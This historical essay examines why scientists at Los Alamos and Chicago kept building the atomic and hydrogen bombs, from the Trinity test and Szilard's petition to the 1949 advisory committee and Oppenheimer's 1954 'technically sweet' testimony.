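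Feynman also described what happened when people learned the purpose of their work. The Army had sent a group of young soldiers to run IBM punched-card machines that calculated the energy of the explosion. Nobody had told them what the numbers were for, and they finished three problems in nine months. With Oppenheimer's help, Feynman got permission to explain it to them in a lecture. They were delighted ("We're fighting a war!"), began working at night without supervision, invented better methods, and solved nine problems in the next three months. Some of the gain came from running several problems through the machines at once. The lecture also gave the soldiers a cause to work for, and it made the calculations interesting, because they now knew that a higher pressure on the cards meant a bigger explosion. Feynman's story doesn't show which of the two made them work harder.

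Shortly before the test, the physicist Robert Christy asked Feynman for a calculation for the design the laboratory was actually going to explode. He wanted it within about a month, and Feynman told him it was impossible. Then Feynman wrote "CAN WE DO IT?" on the blackboard, and his group shouted that they would work double shifts. Feynman's wife died in June, during this work. When he came back after three days, he found cards of several colours going round the machines instead of one set, and asked what was happening. The group told him to get out and said they would explain later. They had found a way to correct errors in a small batch of cards without stopping the main run, and they finished on time.

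### The schedule for Trinity

People at Los Alamos in 1945 were highly committed to their work and under time pressure, and psychologists have since run experiments on how these conditions affect people's willingness to stop and think. In *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn*, a history of the Trinity test, the Los Alamos historian Carr (2021) writes that the laboratory rehearsed the test by blowing up about 100 tons of TNT in the New Mexico desert at 4.37 a.m. on 7 May. Germany had surrendered about nine hours earlier. Two hundred construction workers at the site, who did not know what they were building, repeatedly worked thirty days in a row with a short break between stretches.

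The test also had a political deadline. President Truman was about to meet Stalin at Potsdam to discuss Europe and the war with Japan, and Groves wanted him to know before the talks whether the United States had a working bomb. Groves ordered the test for 16 July. By then the timetable had more to do with the Soviet Union than with Germany, much as Rotblat had feared after the dinner at the Chadwicks'.

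The scientists still did not know whether implosion would work. On 14 July they set off a full-size copy of the device without its plutonium, and the first results suggested that the real one would fail. Hans Bethe went over the data and concluded that it would probably succeed. George Kistiakowsky, the chemist in charge of the explosives, bet Oppenheimer a month's salary against ten dollars that it would work. Because there were not enough good blocks of high explosive, Kistiakowsky had earlier spent most of a night drilling into faulty ones with a dental drill and filling their air gaps with molten explosive.

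When Germany surrendered in May 1945, the scientists at Los Alamos had worked on implosion for most of a year and were weeks from testing whether it worked. Curiosity and momentum made it hard to leave before the test. So did the war with Japan, as fighting continued in Burma, China, Borneo and the Philippines. If Germany had surrendered in the autumn of 1944, when implosion looked hopeless, we would have a much better idea of which of these reasons mattered.

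### Reactions to the test

The device exploded at about half past five in the morning. Kistiakowsky slapped Oppenheimer on the back and said Oppenheimer owed him ten dollars. Oppenheimer's brother Frank thought that he and Robert had said only "it worked". Isidor Rabi, who was watching as a consultant, compared Oppenheimer's walk afterwards to the film "High Noon", "this kind of strut". Norris Bradbury, who had supervised the bomb's assembly and later became the laboratory's director, said he had no deep emotional thoughts about the test and was "just damned pleased that it went off".

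Others became frightened, some of them quickly. Ben Benjamin, a photographer, said the explosion was beautiful. His boss, Julian Mack, answered at once, "No, it's terrible", and later explained that he had been thinking of the moral implications. Stanislaw Ulam, who had stayed behind at Los Alamos, could see on his colleagues' faces when they returned that something grave had happened to their outlook on the future. Weisskopf remembered that they were first elated, then noticed they were tired, and then became worried.

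In the 1975 talk, Feynman recalled that he sat on a jeep playing the drums amid the parties, while Wilson sat moping. "It's a terrible thing that we made," Wilson told him. Feynman objected that Wilson had started it and got the rest of them into it. He concluded that Wilson was the only one still thinking, but Mack's answer to Benjamin shows that he was wrong. The date of the scene is also uncertain. In 1975 Feynman placed the drumming after the test, but in 1981 he placed it after Hiroshima, while people there "were dying and struggling". The date matters because celebrating a successful test is not the same as celebrating an attack on a city.

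Some people at Los Alamos celebrated after Hiroshima. Otto Frisch, an Austrian-born physicist with the British group, felt sick when he saw friends rushing to the telephone to book tables at a hotel in Santa Fe. He understood that they were elated by the success of their work, but he thought it ghoulish to celebrate.

These reactions are often the best-remembered part of the story, but they are poor evidence of why people had stayed. Relief after a year of doubt would look much the same whether a man had worked for love of the problem or to end the war. Weisskopf went to Wilson's meeting and worried after the test, yet Word and Silence also quotes him as saying that "the thought of quitting did not even cross my mind". He evidently had moral concerns about the bomb but did not treat them as a reason to stop making it.

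### The scientists in Chicago

The Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, under the physicist Arthur Compton, had worked out how to produce the plutonium. It finished its main task some months before Trinity, and several of its scientists began to consider what the government should do with the bomb.

The first result was the Franck report of 11 June 1945. James Franck, a German émigré physicist, chaired a committee whose members included Leo Szilard and the chemist Glenn Seaborg. Seaborg told the Academy of Achievement that the question arose once Germany had surrendered and it looked as if the bomb would work. The committee argued that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy trust in the United States and start an arms race. It recommended demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of the United Nations.

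On 12 July Farrington Daniels, the laboratory's director, polled 150 of its scientists for Compton. The two men published the result in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1948. Each scientist chose one of five courses:

| Course of action | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in the most effective military way to bring a prompt surrender at the least cost in American lives | 23 | 15% |
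| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Make no military use of the bomb, but demonstrate it publicly | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the work as secret as possible and do not use the bomb in this war | 3 | 2% |

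The most popular answer, a "military demonstration in Japan", is also the least clear, because it could mean a bomb on an empty bay or on a naval base. Only 15 per cent wanted to go straight to the most effective military use, so most of these scientists wanted some kind of warning first. But the first three courses, which received 87 per cent of the votes, all allowed for full use if Japan refused to surrender.

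Szilard wanted something stronger, so he wrote a petition to the President and asked colleagues at other laboratories to circulate it. He began by noting that scientists had started work on the bomb because the United States might be attacked with one, and that this danger had passed. The signers warned that using the bomb would open the door to "an era of devastation on an unimaginable scale", and they asked the President not to use it "in the present phase of the war". In a covering letter, Szilard admitted that the petition might have little effect, but he wanted scientists to put their moral opposition on record. He wrote that many people blamed individual Germans for not protesting against their country's crimes, even though those Germans would have risked their lives by doing so, while American scientists risked only the displeasure of their superiors.

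### Teller's letter to Szilard

Edward Teller was one of the people Szilard wrote to. In *Seven Hours of Reminiscences* (Teller, 1983), Teller recalls that he was inclined to sign the petition but did not want to circulate it at Los Alamos without asking Oppenheimer. By his account, Oppenheimer made some rude remarks about Szilard and said that scientists had no right to use their prestige to influence political decisions. He added that the leaders in Washington were wise and understood the psychology of the Japanese. Teller mostly felt relieved that he did not have to decide.

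Years later Teller learned that Oppenheimer had just given political advice himself. Oppenheimer, Compton, Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, made up a scientific panel that advised the government on the bomb. On 16 June they reported that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". The panel's advice is on record, but Teller's account of his private talk with Oppenheimer calls for some caution, because he wrote it long after the two had fallen out.

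Teller's reply to Szilard, dated 2 July 1945, is the best evidence from the time that fascination kept someone at work. (Szilard's covering letter is dated 4 July, which Teller put down to Szilard's odd habits.) Teller wrote that he had no hope of clearing his conscience, because the things they were working on were so terrible that no protest would save their souls. "I worked because the problems interested me", he explained, and he would have felt it "a great restraint not to go ahead". He wrote that he could not claim to have worked out of duty, because a sense of duty could keep him out of such work but could not get him into it against his inclinations.

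Teller's statement is very close to what Oppenheimer said nine years later about things that are technically sweet. Teller made it two weeks before Trinity, when he had no success to look back on. He was not boasting, since he told Szilard that the project had brought him "more trouble than pleasure", so a problem can evidently hold someone's interest even when he isn't enjoying the work.

Teller was not a typical member of the laboratory, though. He had avoided the implosion calculations and spent much of the war on the hydrogen bomb, so he had chosen some of the problems that interested him. He also knew that Oppenheimer would probably read the letter, and sent him a copy with a friendly note saying he thought they agreed on the main points. Teller therefore had a reason to play down his sympathy for the petition, but that hardly explains why he would invent an interest in physics.

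Teller had other arguments besides interest. He told Szilard that he would quit if Szilard convinced him that the moral objections were valid. But he did not think anyone could outlaw a single weapon, and he thought the best hope was to make the public understand what another war would mean. For that purpose, he wrote, "actual combat use might even be the best thing".

Later in life he gave a more conventional account. He told the Academy of Achievement that the purpose of Los Alamos was to make sure the United States would be first, and that "We feared it would be the Nazis." He had not mentioned the Nazis to Szilard in 1945, though Szilard would have understood that fear better than most. Both accounts may be true, since he may have joined out of fear and continued out of interest.

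### A petition at Los Alamos

Someone else may have circulated the petition if Teller did not. Lilli Hornig, a young chemist who worked on the explosives, recalled in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Lilli Hornig's Interview* (2011) that a petition reached her just after the test. She thought it had come from Chicago, or possibly from Oak Ridge, the uranium plant in Tennessee. She and friends in her group signed it, hoping "in our innocence" that the government might stage a demonstration and invite the Japanese to watch.

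Hornig had fled Berlin as a child after the Nazis threatened to put her father in a concentration camp. She said that many of the scientists had worked on the bomb hoping it might deter Hitler, and that they did not have the same gut feeling about using it once the European war was over. She also remembered that a lot of people left right away, including Kistiakowsky. That can't be correct about Kistiakowsky, who was at Trinity in July. She was speaking sixty-six years later and had probably confused the end of the war in Europe with the end of the war against Japan.

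Her husband Donald had designed the unit that fired the detonators and had sat alone with the bomb on top of its tower during the storm before the test. She said he and Kistiakowsky drove home exhausted and "quite exhilarated" because the test had succeeded. She was not sure whether he was back yet when she signed. His exhilaration at the test and her objection to using the bomb on people came within a day or so of each other.

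### Free time or leadership?

Scientists at Chicago produced a report, a poll and a petition, while at Los Alamos there was one meeting and a half-remembered list of signatures. Teller's explanation was that the Chicago scientists had finished their work and had time to think. If he was right, Chicago is a rough control group for Los Alamos. Its scientists had similar training, had joined for similar reasons and also knew that Germany was beaten, but they had no urgent problem to solve.

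The same thing seems to have happened at Los Alamos once its own work was done. In October 1945 Oppenheimer said of its scientists that "all they think about now" was the social and economic implications of the bomb. But by then the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had been in the newspapers for two months, and would have made people think however busy they were.

The leaders of the two laboratories also handled discussion differently. Compton asked for the poll and sat on the scientific panel, so he knew that the question was open and let his staff discuss it. Oppenheimer warned Wilson not to hold his meeting, steered it when it took place, and talked Teller out of the petition. News from Chicago still reached Los Alamos through Wilson, who travelled there about once a month as a courier of technical information and passed on talk about a demonstration in both directions. But the scientists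 at Los Alamos never put the idea into a signed report.

Chicago also had Szilard, who had helped to start the American project in 1939 and would probably have made trouble anywhere.

Leadership seems to have mattered at least as much as free time. Wilson's group met during the laboratory's busiest months, so being busy did not stop them from raising the question. Oppenheimer's answer persuaded them to drop it. Free time probably made a bigger difference afterwards, because people need time to write reports and collect signatures.

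The Chicago scientists mostly asked how to use the bomb, not whether to make it. Daniels's poll offered five choices, none of which was to stop work, and the Franck committee wanted a demonstration, which required a finished bomb. Even without an absorbing problem to distract them, very few of them expressed moral hesitation about the work itself. This suggests that fascination was not the only thing that kept such doubts down at Los Alamos.

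### Oppenheimer's speech of 2 November 1945

By the autumn of 1945 Oppenheimer wanted to go back to physics. Teller remembered meeting him on the way to the laboratory and hearing him say, "Touch me. I just resigned as director." On 16 October Oppenheimer told an audience at Los Alamos that if nations added atomic bombs to their arsenals, mankind would one day "curse the names of Los Alamos and Hiroshima".

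Two and a half weeks later he spoke to the Association of Los Alamos Scientists, which laboratory members had formed to campaign for control of the bomb. He set aside the usual motives for the work and called it an "organic necessity". "If you are a scientist you cannot stop such a thing," he told them, and he said a scientist had to be "willing to take the consequences".

He may have meant that no scientist could prevent the bomb, because anyone could use the physics. That argument has considerable merit, and it was part of the case for telling the United Nations. But he offered it as the reason "that we did this job", which suggests something stronger, that scientists could not have held themselves back. After Hiroshima, he had similarly told a reporter that he was a little scared of what he had made, but that a scientist could not hold back progress out of fear of what the world would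 do with it.

Oppenheimer admitted that the work had taught the scientists little in any deep sense, so a scientist's belief in finding out how the world works explains little about the bomb. The other half of his creed, giving mankind more power over nature, fits better. It also most obviously raises the question of what people will do with that power.

His listeners had good reason to like Oppenheimer's argument that they could not have done otherwise and still have been scientists. Many of them had stayed after Germany fell without quite deciding to, and had since read what their bombs did to two cities. But Rotblat had left the project and remained a scientist. His work on the bomb convinced him that even pure research soon finds some application, and he wanted to decide for himself how his would be used. He gave up his old line of research and spent the rest of his academic career at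 a medical college and hospital, using nuclear physics in medicine.

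## The hydrogen bomb, opposed in 1949 and accepted in 1951

In October 1949 the General Advisory Committee told the Atomic Energy Commission not to make an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, and six of its members wrote that nobody should ever produce one. By June 1951 Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam had found a design that looked as if it would work. That month Oppenheimer, who had signed the 1949 advice, chaired a meeting in Princeton where he, Fermi and other physicists worked out how to build the bomb.

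A scientist who changes his mind when the design improves is close to the best evidence of fascination we could hope for. But much else had changed in those twenty months, and the scientists had more than one reason to care whether a design worked.

### The classical Super

In 1949 the committee was judging a design that physicists now call the classical Super, in which a fission bomb would ignite deuterium with the help of tritium. Nobody was sure that the deuterium would ignite. Making the tritium would also take a lot of reactor capacity that could otherwise produce plutonium, so each hydrogen bomb would mean fewer atomic bombs.

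The hydrogen bomb fascinated physicists long before it looked practical. Galison and Bernstein write that many were entranced by the prospect of making a reaction on earth that had existed only in the stars. In October 1945 Norris Bradbury, the new director of Los Alamos, told a meeting of the laboratory's leaders that someone would some day have to know whether a "Super", or hydrogen bomb, was feasible, and that the only way to finally answer such a question was to build something. He said further tests would give the staff some intellectual stimulus, and another Trinity "might even be FUN". But he did not expect anyone to build a Super in their time, and he compared the work to studying cancer, which people do without wanting to catch the disease.

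A few days before Bradbury spoke, the government's scientific panel of Compton, Fermi, Lawrence and Oppenheimer had recommended against developing the hydrogen bomb. They knew the work would involve a good deal of new basic science, but Compton wrote that they would "prefer defeat in war" to a victory won through the human disaster of using the weapon. So scientific interest did not decide their advice in 1945. By 1947 or 1948 Compton had changed his mind and wanted the United States to have the bomb first, although nobody had yet found a workable design. Galison and Bernstein attribute this to growing hostility between the United States and the Soviet Union.

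In April 1946 a conference at Los Alamos concluded that a Super would probably work, and that simple changes would fix any doubtful components. Philip Morrison had pleaded with Robert Serber, a more critical theorist, to attend because he feared that the "enthusiasts" would otherwise start a large programme without a decision by the President.

The conference's conclusion rested on weak calculations. According to Bethe, the full calculation was too complex for any computer of the time, and physicists knew that their simplified versions left out important factors. In many reports from these years, they put off the full calculation until fast computers became available. Fermi told the General Advisory Committee in March 1947 that the work needed a theorist of Teller's ability who was also very pessimistic about the bomb's chances.

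### The advice of October 1949

The Soviet atomic test of August 1949 made the question urgent. Teller and Lewis Strauss, an atomic energy commissioner, proposed full-scale development of the Super, and the Commission asked its advisers for an opinion. They met in Washington on 29 and 30 October, without Glenn Seaborg, who was in Europe.

The committee called in its witnesses one at a time. In *Hans Bethe's Interview (1982)*, from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Bethe remembered seeing George Kennan, the State Department's expert on the Soviet Union, come out as he waited to go in. The members mainly wanted to know whether the bomb would work. Bethe thought he had probably told them that it was uncertain, and he volunteered his view that the United States should not build it. Herbert York, a physicist who later wrote a history of the decision, told the National Security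 Archive that the committee discussed ethics as well as technical questions.

The members of the General Advisory Committee supported other work on nuclear weapons. In the first part of their report, they asked for more production of fissionable material, more work on atomic weapons for the battlefield, and a new project to produce neutrons. In the second, they said that no member would endorse a high-priority effort on the Super, and that their reasons came "in large part" from its technical nature. They could not tell whether it would destroy a given area more cheaply than atomic bombs. But they had put the odds of success within five years at better than even, so they can't have rejected the Super as impossible.

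All the members present agreed that an all-out effort would be wrong at that moment and hoped that somehow nobody would develop the weapon. They disagreed about how firmly the United States should promise not to build it, so they wrote two annexes.

Oppenheimer, Conant and four others signed the majority annex. They argued that the dangers to mankind wholly outweighed any military advantage, and that the Super might become "a weapon of genocide" because there was no limit to its size. They thought that an American programme would not deter the Soviet Union from trying to build one, and that if the Soviets used it, the United States could reply just as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. They also argued that by holding back, the United States could provide "by example some limitations on the totality of war". They wanted an unqualified commitment not to develop the weapon.

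Fermi and Rabi wrote the minority annex, which used stronger moral language than the majority annex. They said that no ethical principle that grants people individuality and dignity could justify using such a weapon, even against residents of an enemy country. They called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted the President to tell the public that starting the programme was wrong "on fundamental ethical principles". But their proposal left more room for building the bomb. The United States would invite other nations to join it in a pledge not to develop the weapon, and its own commitment would depend on the Soviet answer. They thought existing methods could probably detect a test by anyone who broke the pledge.

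Most of these objections do not depend on the design being poor. A Super that was easier to build would still kill vast numbers of civilians, and more bombs would probably be built. If the annexes gave the members' full reasons, the new design of 1951 should have alarmed them more.

The technical doubts seem to have mattered more to some of them than the annexes suggest. On 21 October, nine days before he signed the majority's statement, Oppenheimer had written to Conant that "it would be folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon". He worried that the country would commit itself to the Super as the way to save the peace. Yet Time's *THE OPPENHEIMER CASE* records that when a lawyer questioned him in 1954 about the annex he had signed, he agreed that it opposed the programme itself and not only a crash programme. Conant testified that he had opposed the bomb as strongly as anybody on the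 committee, for political, strategic and "highly technical" reasons.

### The calculations of 1950

President Truman overruled the committee on 31 January 1950. He kept his announcement as low-key as possible, telling the Commission to "continue its work" on atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. In early March he removed any doubt by secretly ordering an all-out effort, according to The New York Review of Books.

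Bethe visited Los Alamos around 1 April and tried to defend the committee's advice, but met "almost universal hostility". The whole laboratory seemed enthusiastic and was working at high speed. Ted Taylor, a young designer of fission bombs there, later described the attractions of weapons work, but others may simply have been glad of a clear order. Whatever the reason, the enthusiasm came about a year before the design that worked. The laboratory still had some reason to trust the old calculations, which were soon proved wrong.

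Ulam had checked part of the theory on his own initiative, without a fast computer. With help from Cornelius Everett, he found that the 1946 calculations by Teller's group were wrong and that the bomb would need an extraordinary amount of tritium. That summer Ulam and Fermi found further difficulties. Bethe writes that the committee's technical scepticism turned out to be far more justified than its members had dreamed in 1949.

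Meanwhile much of the laboratory was preparing a fusion experiment for May 1951 at Eniwetok, in a test series called Greenhouse. The experiment addressed another part of the problem that nobody had seriously doubted they could solve in principle. Ulam's results made it largely pointless, because it no longer led to a bomb, but the laboratory carried on with full energy. Bethe saw this as proof of how far people would follow Teller's lead. Momentum clearly played a part too, since a date, a test site and a large team were already in place.

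According to Bethe, Teller was "desperate" between October 1950 and January 1951. He proposed one complicated scheme after another to rescue the classical Super, and asked for the laboratory to be essentially at his disposal for another year or more. He was clearly committed to the hydrogen bomb even without a good design for it.

### The meeting in Princeton

The outlook for the hydrogen bomb changed between January and May 1951. In the Teller–Ulam design, as public histories describe it, radiation from a fission bomb compresses a separate fusion stage. Teller and Ulam set out half of the concept in a paper of 9 March, and Teller thought of the other half within a month. Ulam had made his discovery while studying fission weapons. Bethe found the idea about as surprising as the discovery of fission had been to physicists in 1939, and believed that despair had driven Teller to it.

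Gordon Dean, by then chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, wanted everybody with a view on hydrogen weapons to sit round one table and "get the blackboard out". Oppenheimer presided over the resulting two-day meeting in June 1951, which included Bradbury, Fermi, Bethe, Teller, John von Neumann and the Princeton physicist John Wheeler. They drew pictures on the board and made calculations. In his 1954 testimony, printed in *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, Dean said that by the end everyone was convinced that for the first time they had an idea that looked feasible, and all were enthusiastic "without exception". He found Oppenheimer afterwards "almost thrilled that we had something here that looked as though it might work". Four days later Dean committed the Commission to a new plant for which it had no money in the budget.

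The meeting was less of a surprise than Dean made it sound. He believed Teller had brought the idea to Princeton in his head, but when Bethe went to Los Alamos in early June, everybody in the Theoretical Division was already talking about it, and some members of the General Advisory Committee also knew of it. Bethe told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that he gave the main presentation because Teller thought Oppenheimer, Rabi and a few others would receive it better from Bethe.

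Dean was also a witness for Oppenheimer. The Commission had charged that Oppenheimer strongly opposed the hydrogen bomb in the autumn of 1949 "and subsequently", so evidence of his enthusiasm in 1951 helped his defence. Bethe, another defence witness, testified that Oppenheimer supported the new programme "entirely and wholeheartedly". Neither man was a neutral witness, but Dean had disagreed with Oppenheimer in 1949, and many others at the meeting could have contradicted Dean's account.

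Oppenheimer's mood seems to have changed that spring. The historian Martin Sherwin, who interviewed Bethe in 1982, had seen February 1951 entries in Dean's diary to the effect that Oppenheimer was discouraging people from getting too enthusiastic about the programme.

It is harder to know why the people at the table were pleased. Dean remembered that they finally had "something foreseeable" and that the bickering was gone. After more than a year of quarrelling over a project in which every new result was discouraging, a plan they could all accept would have been a relief, whether or not the physics interested them.

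### The Mike test and Teller's departure

By the end of the summer of 1951, Los Alamos had fully committed to the new design and was planning to test it in a device called Mike. Bradbury and his colleagues urged Teller to direct the theoretical work. Teller wanted to hold the test a few months earlier, thought the laboratory lacked the right people, and disliked some of those he would have to work with. He left in September and began campaigning for a second weapons laboratory.

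According to the American Nuclear Society's *The spark of the Super*, Teller also refused to sign the patent jointly with Ulam and did not go to the Pacific to see the test. He had helped invent the design that won everyone over, but he left the project before it was built. He had done much the same in 1944, when he liked the idea of implosion but declined to do the calculations. Fascination with an idea may not be enough to keep someone working through a year of engineering, particularly when he also wants credit and control.

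The others finished the work without him. Wheeler's group in Princeton, Project Matterhorn, used new computers to calculate how the fuel would burn. The theoretical design ran into serious difficulties in early 1952, and the Los Alamos group solved them by June. The explosion on 1 November 1952 destroyed the island of Elugelab, as the National Security Archive records. Designers could now work on a bomb that an aircraft could carry, for a series of tests in the spring of 1954.

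### Bethe's refusal and return

Bethe told the 1954 hearing that he had not paid much attention to the morality of the atomic bomb during the war, because he and his colleagues had a very hard job to do and wanted to get it done. When Teller visited him in Ithaca, New York, in October 1949 and asked him to return to Los Alamos full time, he did think about the moral question and found it very difficult.

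Bethe's account in *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* suggests that the physics tempted him. Teller brought new technical ideas, and Bethe was "quite impressed". But Bethe also thought that developing a still bigger bomb would be terrible, and he talked it over at length with his wife. A few days later he and Teller sought advice from Oppenheimer, who was equally undecided. Bethe then discussed with Victor Weisskopf what a hydrogen-bomb war would be like. They concluded that even if their side won, the world would no longer be one they wanted to preserve. They went over it again with the physicist George Placzek on the drive from Princeton to New York. When Bethe arrived, he telephoned Teller and refused to join him.

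He later criticised the bomb in public and proposed trying again to reach an agreement with the Soviet Union, with a time limit of perhaps six months or a year. He thought governments might find it easier to give up a weapon that did not yet exist.

When the Korean War broke out in June 1950, Bethe offered Los Alamos his help, including on the hydrogen bomb. He hoped to prove that no such bomb could work, and told the hearing this was his main motive for starting on fusion weapons. A convincing proof would have applied to the Soviet Union as well, and he thought it would have made the United States safer than having the bomb. The design was in serious trouble when he came, so its appeal can't explain his decision. During the worst months of 1950 he often hoped the Soviets were wasting their efforts on the same problem.

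The new design ended that hope. Herbert Marks, one of Oppenheimer's lawyers, asked Bethe whether he would have felt differently in 1949 if the design had existed then. Bethe said it was very difficult to answer, but "I believe it might have been different." He felt that if hydrogen bombs were possible, the United States should have them "first and as soon as possible".

He admired the idea, which he called "a stroke of genius", but said he had accepted the work because of what the Soviets could do with such a weapon. His account fits fear of the Soviets better than fascination, though he may have found fear easier to admit.

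Bethe spent eight months at Los Alamos in 1952, during a critical period in the design of Mike. He testified that he still had "inner troubles" about working on the bomb and that he might have done the wrong thing, "but I have done it". In an essay he wrote later that year, he said that once a country is in a race it must try to win, but that he could never understand how anyone felt enthusiasm for going ahead. This is hard to reconcile with Dean's memory that everyone in Princeton was enthusiastic, since Bethe was the main speaker there. He may have been excited by the solution while regretting that one existed.

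### Fermi's condition

Fermi's change of position was smaller than his language in 1949 suggests. In 1954 he told the hearing that he had wanted to "outlaw the thing before it was born". If that failed, he thought, the United States should go ahead "with considerable regret". He warned that his memory was partly uncertain, but the committee's report records that some members wanted the commitment not to develop the bomb to depend on the Soviet reply, which confirms his main point.

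Truman decided to go ahead without first trying the pledge. Fermi thought the government should have tried it first, but he had never said he would refuse to help if there was no agreement. By the summer of 1950 he was doing calculations with Ulam, and a year later Dean counted him among the most active people at the blackboard in Princeton.

Fermi also had a practical objection in 1949. He found the pressure for a hydrogen bomb "extremely inordinate" and feared it would set back the atomic bomb programme, which was just picking up. In 1954 he said he was not aware of any such setback.

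Curiosity may have played some part in this. When Conant expressed unease in June 1948 about a smaller step towards fusion weapons, Fermi answered that it was unwise "to remain in ignorance of the possibilities", according to the minutes that Galison and Bernstein cite. A physicist might say that because he loved knowledge or because he did not want the Soviets to know more than he did. At the hearing Fermi did not credit the new design with changing his mind. He said that with five years of hindsight he was still unsure what would have been wise.

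### What else had changed by June 1951

Truman's order probably did the most to remove the moral question from discussion. In October 1949 the Commission had asked its advisers whether to start an all-out effort. By June 1951 such an effort was government policy, and Dean had called the Princeton meeting to agree on priorities. Truman had also directed the committee not to discuss the reasons for its advice, and Bethe testified that after the President's decision Oppenheimer would never talk to him about policy. In the autumn of 1950 Oppenheimer had offered to leave the committee if the disagreement had damaged his usefulness, but Dean persuaded him to stay. An adviser who stays after losing an argument will usually help with the next decision. But the order was more than sixteen months old when the group met in Princeton, so it does not explain why the mood improved that spring.

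Truman learned that Klaus Fuchs had confessed to spying for the Soviets just days before making his decision, as Oxford University Press recounts. Fuchs had attended the 1946 conference on the Super, so it was natural to fear that the Soviets had a head start. The confession did not win Bethe over, and he was still arguing publicly against the bomb that spring. By early 1951, scientists who knew about Ulam's calculations also had less reason to worry about what Fuchs had passed on. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), Bethe wrote in a secret 1952 history that a Soviet programme based on Fuchs's information "must have led to the same failure".

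The Korean War was more important, at least to Bethe, and it probably made other scientists more willing to do weapons work too. But the war was almost a year old by the time of the Princeton meeting, and for much of that year people in the programme had been growing more pessimistic. The Communist victory in China also alarmed Washington, but it can't explain the change, because Mao had proclaimed the People's Republic on 1 October 1949, four weeks before the committee advised against the bomb.

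In 1949 the majority had thought it "by no means certain" that the Soviets would produce a hydrogen bomb within a decade. Bethe's new view of Soviet ability in spring 1951 seems to have come from the American design. Once he saw how to build the weapon, he assumed that Soviet physicists could build it too. The Soviets had not yet tested one. Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Fourteen* record that the Air Force studied two later Soviet explosions and noted with relief, in November 1951, that there was no sign of a fusion weapon.

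The atomic bomb programme had also recovered. Dean remembered about fifteen test explosions in 1951. Bethe writes that the number of scientists in the Theoretical Division rose from 22 to 35 during 1950, and that the laboratory only then began to understand fission explosions well enough to use one to ignite a hydrogen bomb. The recovery answered Fermi's complaint that the Super would take resources from more useful work, and it would have done so even if the hydrogen bomb design had been inelegant.

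### What the new design changed

The new design explains the timing better than any of these events. Oppenheimer was discouraging in February and almost thrilled in June, and the design was proposed in between. But the design gave the scientists several reasons to change their minds at once, and a more interesting problem was only one of them.

The 1951 design was far more practical than the 1949 one. Dean testified that the 1949 design would probably never have worked, and that building it would have meant giving up more atomic bombs than the country could spare. The committee had opposed the bomb partly for technical reasons, so its members could have accepted a better design without being fascinated by it.

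The new design was also more frightening, because it could work for the Soviets as well. This was Bethe's reason for accepting the bomb, and it makes sense for him because he had been hoping for a proof that the bomb was impossible. It is a less convincing explanation for Oppenheimer and Fermi. In October 1949 they had signed a report that gave the old design a better than even chance, so they already expected that somebody could probably build a hydrogen bomb. The prospects had improved enormously since the despair of the previous winter, but since October 1949 their estimate had only risen from likely to almost certain.

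In the 1982 interview, Bethe recalled telling a committee of Congress in 1953 or 1954 that the Soviets might have the crucial idea the next day or in twenty years. He also found very plausible a British weapons scientist's suggestion that they got the idea by analysing radioactive debris from the American Mike test. If so, the test helped bring about the Soviet weapon that people had given as the reason for building the American one.

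The remaining explanation is the appeal of the design, which Oppenheimer himself cited in 1954. It fits his excitement in Princeton and how quickly everyone agreed. But the staff at Los Alamos were already enthusiastic in April 1950, before the new design existed, Bethe joined while the old design was failing, and Teller left after finding the new one. Of the people described here, Oppenheimer is the one whose attitude most closely followed the quality of the design.

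At the hearing, Gordon Gray, the chairman of the board, asked George Kennan, who was not a scientist, much the same question that Marks had put to Bethe. Gray asked whether Kennan would have favoured building the hydrogen bomb if a scientist he respected had told him in 1949 that it was probably feasible and more economical than the equivalent number of atomic bombs. Kennan said he would not, at least until the government had decided what part atomic weapons should play in its arsenal. He worried that each side would build all it could until both faced destruction, and a better design did not remove that worry. He did not regard his objection as a moral one, since he thought morality was not relevant to weapons.

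## What Oppenheimer meant at his 1954 hearing

On 13 April 1954, the second day of the hearing, Oppenheimer's lead lawyer, Lloyd Garrison, asked him about his years as chairman of the General Advisory Committee. The questioning was friendly, and Oppenheimer did most of the talking. He was trying to explain why the committee had advised against the hydrogen bomb in October 1949, and whether it would have done so if it had known about the 1951 design. His remark about things that are "technically sweet" comes near the end of that explanation, on page 266 of the second volume of the typed transcript.

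### The words around the sentence

*In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, an abridged transcript edited by the historian Richard Polenberg, prints the passage on pages 46 and 47. Oppenheimer first asked to keep away from technical questions and said it was not "very meaningful" for him to speculate about how the committee would have responded to a better technical picture. He still speculated, saying his judgment "in these things" was that people go ahead with something technically sweet and argue about what to do with it after they have succeeded.

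He added that it had been the same with the atomic bomb, and that he did not think anybody had opposed making it. He also could not "very well imagine" the 1949 report having the same tone if the committee's members had known then what they knew by early 1951. He told the board to ask the others, and expected that some would agree with him and some would not.

So he used a general remark about how people behave to support a guess about one committee. The guess was modest at first, because it concerned the report's tone. Later in the same testimony he went further, saying that with the technical knowledge of 1954, "we should have recommended that we go ahead full steam". In his generation, "should have" could mean either "would have" or "ought to have", and the transcript doesn't make clear which he meant.

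Oppenheimer returned to the subject on Friday 16 April, this time questioned by Gordon Gray, the chairman of the board (Polenberg's edition, pp. 110–111). Gray supposed that Oppenheimer's worry about the hydrogen bomb had grown as the bomb became more practicable. Oppenheimer answered that this was "the opposite of true", though he was speaking about developing the weapon, not using it. When he saw how to do it, he said, it was clear that "one had to at least make the thing". He called the 1949 programme "a tortured thing" that arguably made little technical sense. The 1951 programme, he said, was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that", and the only problem left was the military, political and humane one of what to do with the bomb.

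Oppenheimer used "sweet" on two different days, so the recorder probably didn't mishear it. A mishearing would otherwise be plausible, because the garbled "omelet" that the Federation of American Scientists points out comes only fifteen pages after the famous sentence.

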